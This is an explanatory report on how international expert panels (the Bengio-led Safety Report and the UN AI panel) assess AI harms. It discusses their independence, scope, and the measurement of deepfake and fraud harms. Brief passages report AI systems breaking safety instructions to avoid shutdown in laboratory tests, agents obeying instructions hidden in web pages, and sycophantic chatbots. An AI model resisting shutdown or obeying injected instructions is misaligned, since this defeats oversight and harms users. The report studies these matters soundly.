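# How international expert panels assess present harms and possible future risks from frontier AI

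## What the panels are and what governments ask of them

A general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) system can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as drafting a letter, correcting a computer program and answering a question about a rash. Narrower systems do one job in one field, such as reading eye scans. Developers build general-purpose systems by training neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous collections of text, images and other data. Many newer products are agents, which can plan and act on a computer with little supervision. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, and that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with changes in AI.

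Governments have therefore turned to outside experts, and two international bodies now report to them regularly. One, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the *International AI Safety Report* (the Safety Report). The other is the United Nations panel just quoted (the UN Panel), which Bengio co-chairs. Both must assess harms that people have already suffered, such as fraud using imitated voices, and dangers that have not occurred, such as AI systems operating outside anyone's control.

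### The Safety Report

The UK Government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which already covered both present harms and possible future risks. They listed fairness, privacy and bias among the matters that need attention, and warned of a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the best of that time, together with some narrow systems that could cause harm. Read literally, that definition sets the threshold at the level of late 2023, which widely available products passed long ago, but in current usage the threshold moves as models improve.

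Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had the idea for the report and proposed a global expert panel the week before the AI Safety Summit. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said the idea was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments a common account of climate science and grades its findings on a fixed scale of confidence. The UK Government set out the commission the same day in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Bengio would chair a group of writers who would summarise the best existing research and identify where more was needed. They would not produce new material or make policy or regulatory recommendations.

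An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), followed within six months. It described present harms such as scams and biased decisions, as well as risks such as AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, whose likelihood researchers disputed. Writing of the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI shared early results from a new model, o3, which did far better than its predecessors on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Until shortly before, Bengio had thought one of those tests was out of reach. He added a chair's note asking readers to bear the new capabilities in mind with every risk assessment in the volume.

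For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out topics such as bias and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Emerging risks include some that already have victims, such as AI-generated intimate images and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

### The UN Panel

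The UN panel took longer to set up. In 2023 the Secretary-General convened an advisory body, which proposed a scientific panel in its final report the next year, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Member states took up the proposal in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote.

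The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must write one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may add thematic briefs. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties set up by the same resolution. Their remit excludes military AI. When the Assembly reviews the Compact in 2027, it may decide whether the terms of reference continue, so the panel's future is less settled than UN officials' phrase "standing mechanism" might suggest.

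The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. They first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. On 1 July they published their preliminary report, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva a few days later. It is probably called "preliminary" because it came out less than four months after the first meeting. The United Nations (2026) announced the report as initial work ahead of a first comprehensive report in 2027.

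| Publication | Date | Experts | Meeting of governments it served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, interim | May 2024 | 75 | AI Seoul Summit |
| Safety Report, first full edition | January 2025 | 96 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| Safety Report, second edition | February 2026 | over 100 | India AI Impact Summit |
| UN Panel, preliminary report | July 2026 | 40 | Global Dialogue, Geneva |
| UN Panel, comprehensive report | due 2027 | 40 | Global Dialogue, New York |

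### Synthesis without recommendations

Governments have given both bodies nearly the same instructions: bring together the existing research, and do not tell us what to do about it.

Because the panels synthesise other people's work, they inherit its gaps. If nobody has counted the victims of a type of fraud, a panel cannot supply the number. The UN Panel points to a related weakness in safety testing, where government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Safety Report has recently gone somewhat beyond summary. Its 2026 edition includes capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It is debatable whether these still count as summaries of existing work, but without them the report would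 have had little concrete to offer on the years ahead.

The ban on recommendations is hard to observe. The General Assembly asked for work that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so a panel may report that a safeguard fails in many tests, or that a type of law has had a particular effect, but must leave the choice of law to governments. Yet the UN Panel's members write that legal incentives "are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and that agentic AI "demands action". A strict reader would call the first statement a recommendation. The Safety Report's disclaimer has also loosened slightly. In 2023 the UK Government ruled out policy recommendations altogether, while the 2025 and 2026 editions disclaim only "specific" ones. When a sentence in either document contains "should" or "need", readers can check whether the cited evidence is enough to support it or whether it also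 depends on a judgement about what a society ought to value.

Neither body can enforce anything. The UN Panel cannot set rules, and no government has to act on the findings of the Panel or the Safety Report.

### Harm, hazard, incident and risk

The OECD provides the most widely usable vocabulary for this subject. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) groups its terms by whether harm has happened. It draws on a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks, and on long discussions with government delegates and experts.

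An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm may be:

- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

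An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not, so near misses count as hazards. Perset and Aranda also grade incidents by severity. An incident is serious if it causes a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. A serious incident becomes a disaster when it disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. They add that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

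Risk depends on both the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. The OECD's companion page, *Name it to tame it*, gives the example that an explosion at a chemical plant poses a greater risk where many people live nearby, because the consequences would be worse.

The phrase "could plausibly lead" sets no minimum probability, so calling something a hazard doesn't indicate how likely the harm is. "Directly or indirectly" includes cases where the AI system was only one of several causes. Perset and Aranda use "harm" for both potential and actual damage, which is broader than its ordinary meaning. "Documented harm" is a safer term for damage that has occurred and been recorded, and "prospective risk" for possible damage that has not occurred, or not on the scale people fear.

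### Three distinctions that are easy to merge

Whether a harm has happened yet, how sure anyone can be about it and how bad it is are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. People who argue about AI often sort the dangers into just two groups, with present, certain and fairly mild harms in one and future, uncertain and severe harms in the other. Bengio and colleagues come close to this in their 2026 summary, which contrasts risks with documented harms against others that "remain more uncertain but could be severe".

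Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, illustrates this well. The UN Panel describes the case of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after intense exchanges with a companion chatbot. His mother told the US Congress that when he disclosed severe distress, the system neither suggested professional help nor alerted a guardian. The harm is severe and has already happened, but how far the chatbot caused it remains uncertain. Plaintiffs in recent lawsuits allege that such products contributed to deaths, and the Panel words the connection carefully, using "linked to" in one place and "alleges" in another.

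Next week a chatbot will flatter somebody with a poor business plan. This future event is about as certain as anything in this field, and in most cases it will do the user very little harm.

Perset and Aranda also treat these matters separately. Their eleven dimensions of harm include severity, timeframe and materialisation (whether the harm has occurred), but not certainty. For future events, the definition of risk accounts for certainty through probability. For past events, the uncertainty is about cause and extent, and resolving it takes investigation rather than forecasting.

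### The evidence dilemma

Both panels say their work responds to what they call the evidence dilemma. Bengio wrote in the 2025 edition that measures governments take early, on limited evidence, might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to limit the damage if capabilities leap ahead. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues strengthened the warning about acting early, adding that early interventions can do harm and become entrenched.

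The UN Panel states more briefly on its *Preliminary Report* page that good AI policy depends on scientific evidence, which may become clear only after the chance to use it has passed. This states the risk of waiting but only implies the risk of acting too soon. A reader who saw only the UN wording could take it as an argument for acting quickly, which the Safety Report's wording is not. Whether governments should act early is a separate question that depends on how much harm would come from acting too late or too soon.

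The dilemma makes it hard for panels to decide what evidence to accept. Bengio and colleagues concede that their evidence is uneven. They have solid observations for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity, but rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis for risks from future capabilities. A panel that accepted only recorded cases would have to leave out every danger without a precedent, however severe. If it also accepts laboratory results, a conjecture may appear beside a count of victims and look equally well established. The UN Panel's summary has this problem to some extent. One paragraph covers documented abuse imagery, deaths and cyberattacks, and the next turns to "catastrophic outcomes" and cites laboratory settings in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Such an experiment shows that a system can behave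 this way under conditions that researchers arranged, but not how often the behaviour occurs elsewhere or what damage would follow.

Evidence also accumulates slowly for harms that are clearly under way. Bengio and colleagues call the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery well documented, but say that systematic data on its frequency and severity remain limited.

The boundary between the two groups also moves. In January 2025 Bengio placed AI-enabled hacking among the additional risks for which evidence was "gradually emerging". In February 2026 he and his colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. A panel that left hacking out in 2025 for lack of cases would have been late to cover it, but there were no good grounds for treating every risk on that list as equally close.

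Missing evidence is perhaps the hardest to interpret. If years of heavy use had produced no reports of AI-assisted fraud, that would be reassuring, since victims of fraud tend to notice and complain. But in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, so no incidents would be expected by then, whether or not later systems will be dangerous.

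## Choosing the experts and fixing the scope

When evidence is limited, a panel relies on its members' judgement, so the choice of members matters a good deal. Scope matters at least as much, because members never discuss harms outside it.

### Who writes and who reviews the Safety Report

Under the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures, the chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides the report's scope, writers and wording, and settles any point on which his advisers cannot agree. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line. The UK Government wrote the 2024 procedures for the interim and first full editions and asked for a review before any later one. In July 2025, when planning for the second edition was well under way, the official notice on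 the advisory panel still offered the same document and recorded changes only to the list of members, so those procedures probably still applied.

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues name 33 writers: two lead writers, three chapter leads and 28 others. Most work at universities, think tanks or non-profit research groups, and none lists an AI developer as an employer. Nearly all the institutions are in Europe or North America. The writers sent early drafts to outside specialists, and then a combined draft to three groups:

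- an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated;
- 24 senior advisers, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many such forecasts;
- 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations.

Bengio's advisory panel gives only technical feedback and does not endorse policy. On its July 2025 membership list, more than half the nominees were officials of governments or international bodies, and Japan's nominee was a Sony executive. Bengio and colleagues still call everyone involved an independent expert, a term that fits a university researcher better than a serving official. Their figure of over 100 experts includes nominees and advisers as well as the writers, who make up about a third of the total.

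OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the 2026 draft. Developers can correct technical mistakes that others would miss, but they also have reasons to want a softer text. The procedures do not require the writers to publish reviewers' comments or explain why they rejected any, so outsiders cannot tell what changes a company requested or whether the writers made them. No Chinese developer appears among the 2026 reviewers, although Bengio listed one, Zhipu, for the 2025 edition. Five of the civil society reviewers, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employ people who wrote the report, so the civil society review was only partly external.

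The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute to which Bengio belongs. The secretariat advises the chair on whom to recruit. The UK Government (2025) committed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home for it. For now, the UK government supplies much of the staff for a report on a field in which its own institute is active, and the main protection against its influence is the chair's authority over the text.

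### The UN Panel's forty members

UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 experts, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says they come from academia, companies, civil society, government and international organisations.

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI hold 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. That is a far wider range than among the Safety Report's writers, but nationality is a poor indicator of where someone works. For example, the panel lists Hoda Heidari under Iran, while the 2025 Safety Report lists her among its writers as a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

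Panel members serve in a personal capacity as UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. A member employed by an AI company can keep this promise and still have a stake in the findings.

The Panel prepared its preliminary report in one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The Panel mentions no outside reviewers in its account of the process and says wider consultation with external experts is still to come. The Safety Report has a stronger procedure for getting outside input. Three drafters from the United Nations University helped with the Panel's text and answered to the Panel on its substance, and nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union.

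The two panels share several people besides Bengio. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the Safety Report and members of the UN Panel. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Safety Report, is also a member of the UN Panel, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's nominee to the Safety Report, coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat. The UN Panel also cites the 2026 Safety Report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two documents therefore doesn't amount to two independent findings.

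### Interests and asterisks

The 2024 procedures commit the Safety Report to being open about its sources and its contributors' interests, but they include no declaration form, register of interests or rule on when a contributor should step aside. The 2026 edition lists an affiliation beside each name but has no section on shares, consultancy fees or research grants.

Bengio and colleagues treat their sources more carefully. They use an asterisk to mark each "industry-affiliated" reference, meaning that a for-profit AI company published it or that more than half its authors are affiliated with one. The asterisks appear both in the reference list and beside the reference numbers in the text, so readers can see when a claim about a model may come from the company that sells it. Of the first 40 references, 31 have an asterisk, mainly because an early table of example AI systems cites their makers'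 own descriptions.

Readers cannot take a missing asterisk as proof that a paper is independent of industry. The definition leaves out company-funded work by academics. It also leaves out papers with exactly half their authors from industry, unless a company published them. The team also seems to have missed some papers that meet the definition. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most current models, has no asterisk, although nearly all its authors worked at Google. The paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, has none either, although it comes mainly from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Neither paper is important evidence about risk, so these omissions matter little.

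An asterisk doesn't mean that a finding is wrong. Developers often hold the only data on how people misuse their products. A company that reports dangerous behaviour in its own model is, if anything, giving evidence against its commercial interest, so its report deserves less suspicion than a claim that a safeguard worked.

The UN Panel does not mark its references this way. Its case study of software flaws that AI discovered draws partly on Anthropic's announcement about its own model, and readers have to look up the reference to find that out.

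### Objections to the UN Panel's independence

A week after the UN Panel published its report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not shown that it was independent. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) find too little information to establish its independence from either industry or states. The Panel names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with its roots in technology wealth. It does not give the amounts or conditions of the donations, or provide declarations of its members' interests. The researchers say this is not evidence of capture, but they object to having to take the Panel's independence on trust.

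They ask for an itemised declaration from every member, a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules for stepping aside, and pooled funding, so that no government's money pays for a particular output. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of individual declarations, while the IPCC collects them confidentially for a committee to review. The European Commission publishes declarations of interest for the experts on its AI panel, so publication is workable in this field.

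The critics also have connections, which they and their publisher disclose. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and the site that ran the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. Neither fact weakens the argument much, and Dignum's work on the advisory body makes it harder to dismiss her as an opponent of the whole project.

The Panel's report records the members' promise to take no instructions and states that the Panel "exercised full discretion" over what went in. That addresses reasonably well the worry that governments edited this report, but the Panel has set out no procedure to protect the next one. The report also leaves open the questions about employers and donors.

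Tucker and colleagues add that the Panel warns against relying on developers' own tests but then relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. One of their examples is the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. This example is weak because the estimate comes from METR, a non-profit research group. The Anthropic announcement would have been a better example.

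They also complain that the Panel gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more prominence than the harms and inequalities of existing systems. The headings of the Panel's eight main findings don't really support this. Six concern topics such as market concentration, neglected languages, disinformation and children's rights, and only the two on measuring capabilities and on agents cover deception or loss of control at length. Their complaint about method is stronger, because the Panel says it chose "some of the most pressing" risks and opportunities but does not explain how it ranked them.

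In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that a panel can be too far from governments as well as too close. Political interference damages its scientific credibility, but governments may ignore findings from a body in which they have no part. According to Oweke, the developing countries wanted a light channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any such channel. Governments could not agree, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not specify how the Panel should decide its rules of procedure.

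Nearly everyone at the talks wanted to keep the large technology companies at a distance. Oweke doubts this will work, because four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Governments also resisted putting the secretariat in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, preferring to draw on a group of UN agencies. The office still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from several agencies taking part. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the office, which has a policy mandate, and the Panel's scientific work.

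Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to have more protection from governments, while Oweke fears that it could end up with no audience outside its own members. At the IPCC, governments commit themselves to the findings by approving them line by line, but an assessment takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate politics has grown more bitter. A seven-year cycle would be too slow for AI. The Panel probably needs more distance from governments to report annually, and it will have to earn their attention in some other way.

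The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested, as a compromise, that a council of governments could review the annual report and add footnotes, so that readers would see a government's objection next to the scientists' finding. The Assembly did not create such a council. The Initiative's summary, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, also suggested allowing at most three experts with industry ties in each working group.

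UN leaders can blur the line between evidence and advice. The Panel's mandate bars its members from prescribing policy, but at the launch Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He is free to say so, though many people will have heard about the findings and his appeal in the same news story.

### The missing American nominee

Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce represented the United States on the advisory panel for the 2025 Safety Report. In July 2025 the membership list still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department, but the 2026 edition lists none. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), writing on Bengio's website, count 29 nominating nations, down from 30 the year before, and the United States is the only one to have dropped out. Bengio confirmed when the report appeared that the US had declined to back it.

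The 2026 edition refers to nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. This is accurate, since countries and organisations together total 32, but a reader could easily take it to mean more than 30 countries.

Researchers at US institutions are still prominent, making up about a third of the report's writers, and the largest American developers reviewed the draft. But the report lost comment and political support from the US government, which has the most authority over those developers. According to the UN Panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers. The UN Panel has a similar problem, because the United States cast one of the two votes against appointing its members.

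### Two ways of dividing the subject

The Safety Report sorts risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use means deliberately using AI to do harm. Malfunctions occur when a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. Systemic risks arise from widespread deployment, even when nobody intends harm and no system malfunctions. The UN Panel sorts its material mainly by the area of life that AI affects, and it includes benefits.

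| UN Panel domain | Examples | Nearest category in the 2026 Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Progress in reasoning, flaws in tests | None (separate chapter on capabilities) |
| Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture | Disease screening, tutoring, crop warnings | None |
| Economic implications | Jobs, productivity, who gains | Systemic risks: labour market |
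| Security, systems and environmental implications | Cyberattacks, loss of control, energy use | Malicious use: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions: loss of control |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Persuasion, election deepfakes, surveillance | Malicious use: influence and manipulation |
| Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Neglected languages, companion chatbots, abuse imagery | Systemic risks: human autonomy. Malicious use: AI-generated content |
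| Management, governance and reliability | Human oversight, evaluation, types of regulation | Malfunctions: reliability (separate chapter on risk management) |

Sorting harms by cause helps a government see who might prevent them. Police and safeguards against misuse can reduce fraud, and engineers can reduce malfunctions, but the loss of entry-level jobs needs a different response. Some cases fit more than one category. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an AI agent obeys them, the attacker has acted maliciously and the system has also malfunctioned.

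Sorting by area of life helps an education or health ministry find its own subject, but it scatters some harms. The UN Panel discusses sexual deepfakes under both human rights and child safety, and puts energy use in the same domain as cyberattacks. It also repeats some findings in its main findings and its domain chapters, including its figures on persuasion and its figure for attacks on AI coding agents, which succeeded in up to 84% of attempts. Counting mentions is therefore a misleading way to judge which risks the Panel thinks most serious.

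In the European Union's AI Act, "systemic" refers to risks from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Help with building a biological weapon could therefore be a systemic risk under the Act, while the Safety Report classes it as malicious use.

### What the 2026 edition left out

The 2025 Safety Report had 13 sections on particular risks. The 2026 edition dropped six and added one, on risks to human autonomy, leaving eight. Bengio and colleagues say in a footnote that they no longer address bias, copyright, environmental impacts or privacy. A comparison of the two contents pages shows that the other two dropped sections covered the global divide in AI research and development, and market concentration, including the danger that one failure brings down many services at once.

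In his foreword, Bengio gives two main reasons for narrowing the report. Careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier of AI capabilities because uncertainty is high there, and a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN Panel. He adds that the decision followed extensive consultation, but does not say who took part or what they advised. Elsewhere, he and his colleagues point to the Bletchley Declaration's emphasis on safety risks at the frontier.

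The new section on autonomy fits this reasoning only loosely. It covers the effects of AI on critical thinking, and companion apps that already have tens of millions of users. These are serious subjects, but they depend more on how many people use AI and how they use it than on what the most advanced models can do. If they qualify for inclusion, there was a fair case for keeping privacy too.

The choice of scope affects which harms a government sees. Suppose a company uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applications, and the chatbot marks down women. This would fall under the 2025 Safety Report's section on bias, and the UN Panel covers discrimination under human rights. An official who relies on the 2026 Safety Report will find no section on it, although the harm to applicants is the same. If the company instead uses a program built only to rank applications, the case falls outside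 every edition, because the series covers only general-purpose AI.

The UN Panel's remit excludes military AI, and the Panel interprets this as also excluding chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. It can discuss a terrorist group that uses AI to design a pathogen, but not an army that does the same.

There is a good case for narrowing the Safety Report's scope. About 30 writers cannot cover 13 large subjects well every year. Bias and privacy already have established research fields and, in many countries, regulators. Loss of control and AI-assisted weapons development have fewer specialists and less settled evidence, so a careful synthesis is more useful there.

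The strongest argument against choosing topics for their novelty and uncertainty is that a minister has time for one or two reports, and may take a topic's absence from an international assessment as a sign that it is minor. These are also odd criteria for choosing among harms, since a familiar and well-measured harm can hurt more people than a new one. And because the report's writers picked subjects partly for being poorly understood, its many expressions of uncertainty partly reflect that selection and don't show that the evidence on AI risks in general is equally weak.

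The narrower edition also came out at an awkward time, in February 2026, before the UN Panel had held its first meeting. Five months later the Panel covered most of the missing topics, though unevenly. It devotes one of its main findings to concentration among developers and another to unequal capacity to shape AI, and it covers bias and privacy more briefly under human rights. It gives the environment a short passage and an entry in its list of evidence gaps, and mentions a specialised brief as a possible later step. Copyright, which had its own section in the 2025 Safety Report, comes up only in passing, so neither panel currently assesses it properly.

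## Measuring harms that are already happening

One genuine case is enough to show that a harm exists. Governments usually also want to know how often it happens, how badly it hurts people and whether AI caused it. The main sources of evidence differ a good deal in which of these they can show.

| Source | Existence | Frequency | Severity | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single incident | Yes, after proper checks | No | For that case | Sometimes, after an investigation |
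| Incident database | Yes, for many cases at once | No, only a count of publicised cases | Uneven, tilted towards dramatic cases | Rarely |
| Population survey | Yes, on respondents' word | Yes, within the limits of sample and wording | Only if the researchers ask | No |
| Company usage data | Signs of a problem | Share of users whom the company flags | Seldom | No |
| Before-and-after study | Yes, in the group studied | No | Size of the change | Partly |
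| Randomised experiment | Yes, under test conditions | No | Size of the effect | Yes, for the task tested |

### Single incidents

It can be hard to tell from one case whether AI caused any harm at all. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) describes a fraud in which criminals imitated the voice of the head of a British firm's German parent company and persuaded the British firm's chief executive to send $243,000 to a supplier in Hungary. The insurer said the voice was synthetic, but nobody released a recording to prove it. The firm certainly lost the money, but the voice could have been that of a skilled human mimic.

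People sometimes blame AI when it probably wasn't used. In late 2018, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been out of sight for months when his government released a video of his New Year's address. He looked odd in it, and many people, including a Gabonese politician, called it a deepfake, a video faked with AI. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video's appearance as proof that something was wrong with the president. Later forensic analysis found no signs of manipulation. Someone compiling a list of AI harms could mistakenly include this as a coup attempt triggered by a deepfake.

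A well-documented case shows how badly a person can be harmed. It may also show the cause, if investigators can read the messages, compare them with the person's earlier history and rule out other explanations. But it cannot show how common such harm is, because a case in the headlines may be the only one of its kind or one of many thousands.

### Incident databases and rising counts

Incident databases gather such cases in bulk. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies mostly on software, which scans news articles, picks out those that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard, and groups articles about the same event. The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors decide whether it qualifies and whether it belongs with an incident already on file. Grouping stops ten articles about one fraud from counting as ten frauds.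 But both databases depend on published accounts, so a fraud that nobody wrote about will rarely appear in either.

Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 Safety Report that most of the evidence on harms from AI-generated content comes from databases like these. In their chart of "content generation" events from the OECD monitor, the monthly number rises considerably after 2021. Harm may well have risen too, but the chart cannot show by how much. Suppose criminals commit 1,000 voice-clone frauds a year, and journalists report 50 one year and 100 the next because the subject has become fashionable. The count doubles, although the number of victims hasn't changed. The monitor also includes hazards, so some of the events may have harmed nobody.

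A rise in reported AI harms may reflect more news coverage rather than more harm. Readers can test for this by comparing the trend with data that don't depend on journalists, such as banks' fraud losses or hospital admissions. They can also check whether news coverage of AI in general grew at the same pace. A jump just after a famous case or a popular product launch is another reason to suspect that coverage explains the rise.

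A count also needs a denominator, the total to compare it with. Bengio and colleagues report that weekly users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, grew from 200 million to 700 million in a year. If incidents involving ChatGPT had also risen 3.5-fold that year, the rate per user would have stayed the same. A service that supports victims needs to know the number of incidents, whereas a regulator who wants to know whether the product has become more dangerous needs the rate. When a report gives only a number of cases, readers need the denominator to work out the rate, but often nobody knows it.

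Underreporting has the opposite effect, making counts too low. Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions often keep quiet about AI-enabled fraud because they are embarrassed or fear further harm. Enough victims complain to show that the problem exists, but too few for an accurate count. Large losses are also more likely to be recorded than small ones. The news will cover an executive who sends millions to an impostor, but probably not a pensioner who loses a few hundred pounds to a fake grandson. A database therefore misses most ordinary cases and makes the typical loss look larger than it is.

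Underreporting is likely to be worse when victims don't know about the harm or don't want anyone else to know about it. Both are often true of sexual deepfakes.

### Surveys of sexual deepfakes

A survey avoids some of these problems because researchers approach people who would never have contacted a journalist or the police. Researchers also know how many people they asked, so they can calculate the share who report a harm. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that 2.2% of respondents in a survey of over 16,000 people in 10 countries said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent.

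The figure comes from Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults for them in May and June 2023, in Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the United States. The 2.2% combines three experiences:

- 1.2% said someone had created deepfake pornography of them;
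- 1.3% said someone had posted or sent it;
- 1.2% said someone had threatened to post or send it.

These figures add up to more than 2.2% because some people reported more than one experience. Only the 1.2% figure matches the Safety Report's word "generated". The true share is probably somewhat higher, since anything posted must first have been made, but someone may threaten to share a video that doesn't exist. A more accurate summary would be that 2.2% reported the creation, sharing or threatened sharing of deepfake pornography.

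The questions were also narrower than "intimate images" suggests. The researchers first asked about digitally altered images, then asked those who had experienced this whether the material included a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. Somebody whose classmate had used a "nudify" app, which makes a clothed person in a photograph appear naked, would not count if the result was a still picture. The survey also covered only events since the age of 18, so it missed the abuse of schoolchildren. Bengio and colleagues say the overall prevalence of that abuse is unclear.

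How a survey defines abuse can change its result severalfold. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a study of deepfakes in the UK, describes an earlier survey by Flynn and colleagues, who questioned 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in Australia, New Zealand and the UK in 2019. They counted all digitally altered sexual images, whether or not anyone had used AI, and 14.1% of respondents reported abuse. That is more than six times the 2.2% found in the survey done four years later. The countries and ages also differ, so comparing the two figures can't show whether the abuse has grown or shrunk.

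Men in the 2019 survey reported more victimisation overall than women, which conflicts with the Safety Report's conclusion that sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly target women and girls. The broad definition may explain some of the difference, because it covers both a crude edit passed among friends and a realistic video that strangers watch for years. Neither headline percentage distinguishes between such cases or measures how much they hurt the people affected.

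The margin of error for the 2.2% runs from 1.8% to 2.6%, but that accounts only for chance in the choice of respondents. False answers can also distort estimates of rare experiences. If one person in a hundred ticked the wrong box or answered as a joke, those answers alone could produce nearly half of the 2.2%. YouGov screens out automated responses and people who rush, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Victims who don't know about a video lower the figure. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), another survey in several countries, warns that even its high rates may be underestimates, because some victims never learn of the abuse and others choose not to report it.

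The Safety Report also says that 15% of UK adults have seen deepfake pornographic images. This figure, from *Behind the Deepfake*, can't be used to estimate the number of victims, because one widely shared video of a celebrity could account for thousands of viewers.

### Where the 96% comes from

The 2026 Safety Report's summary of key information on AI-generated content states in the present tense: "Studies show that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic." Later, the section cites only one study for this figure, *The State of Deepfakes*, which the Amsterdam company Deeptrace published in September 2019 using figures from June and July of that year. Deeptrace sold deepfake-detection technology, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

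Ajder and colleagues found 14,678 deepfake videos, of which 14,056 (96%) were on pornography sites. Sites devoted to deepfake pornography held 13,254 of these, and mainstream pornography sites held the other 802.

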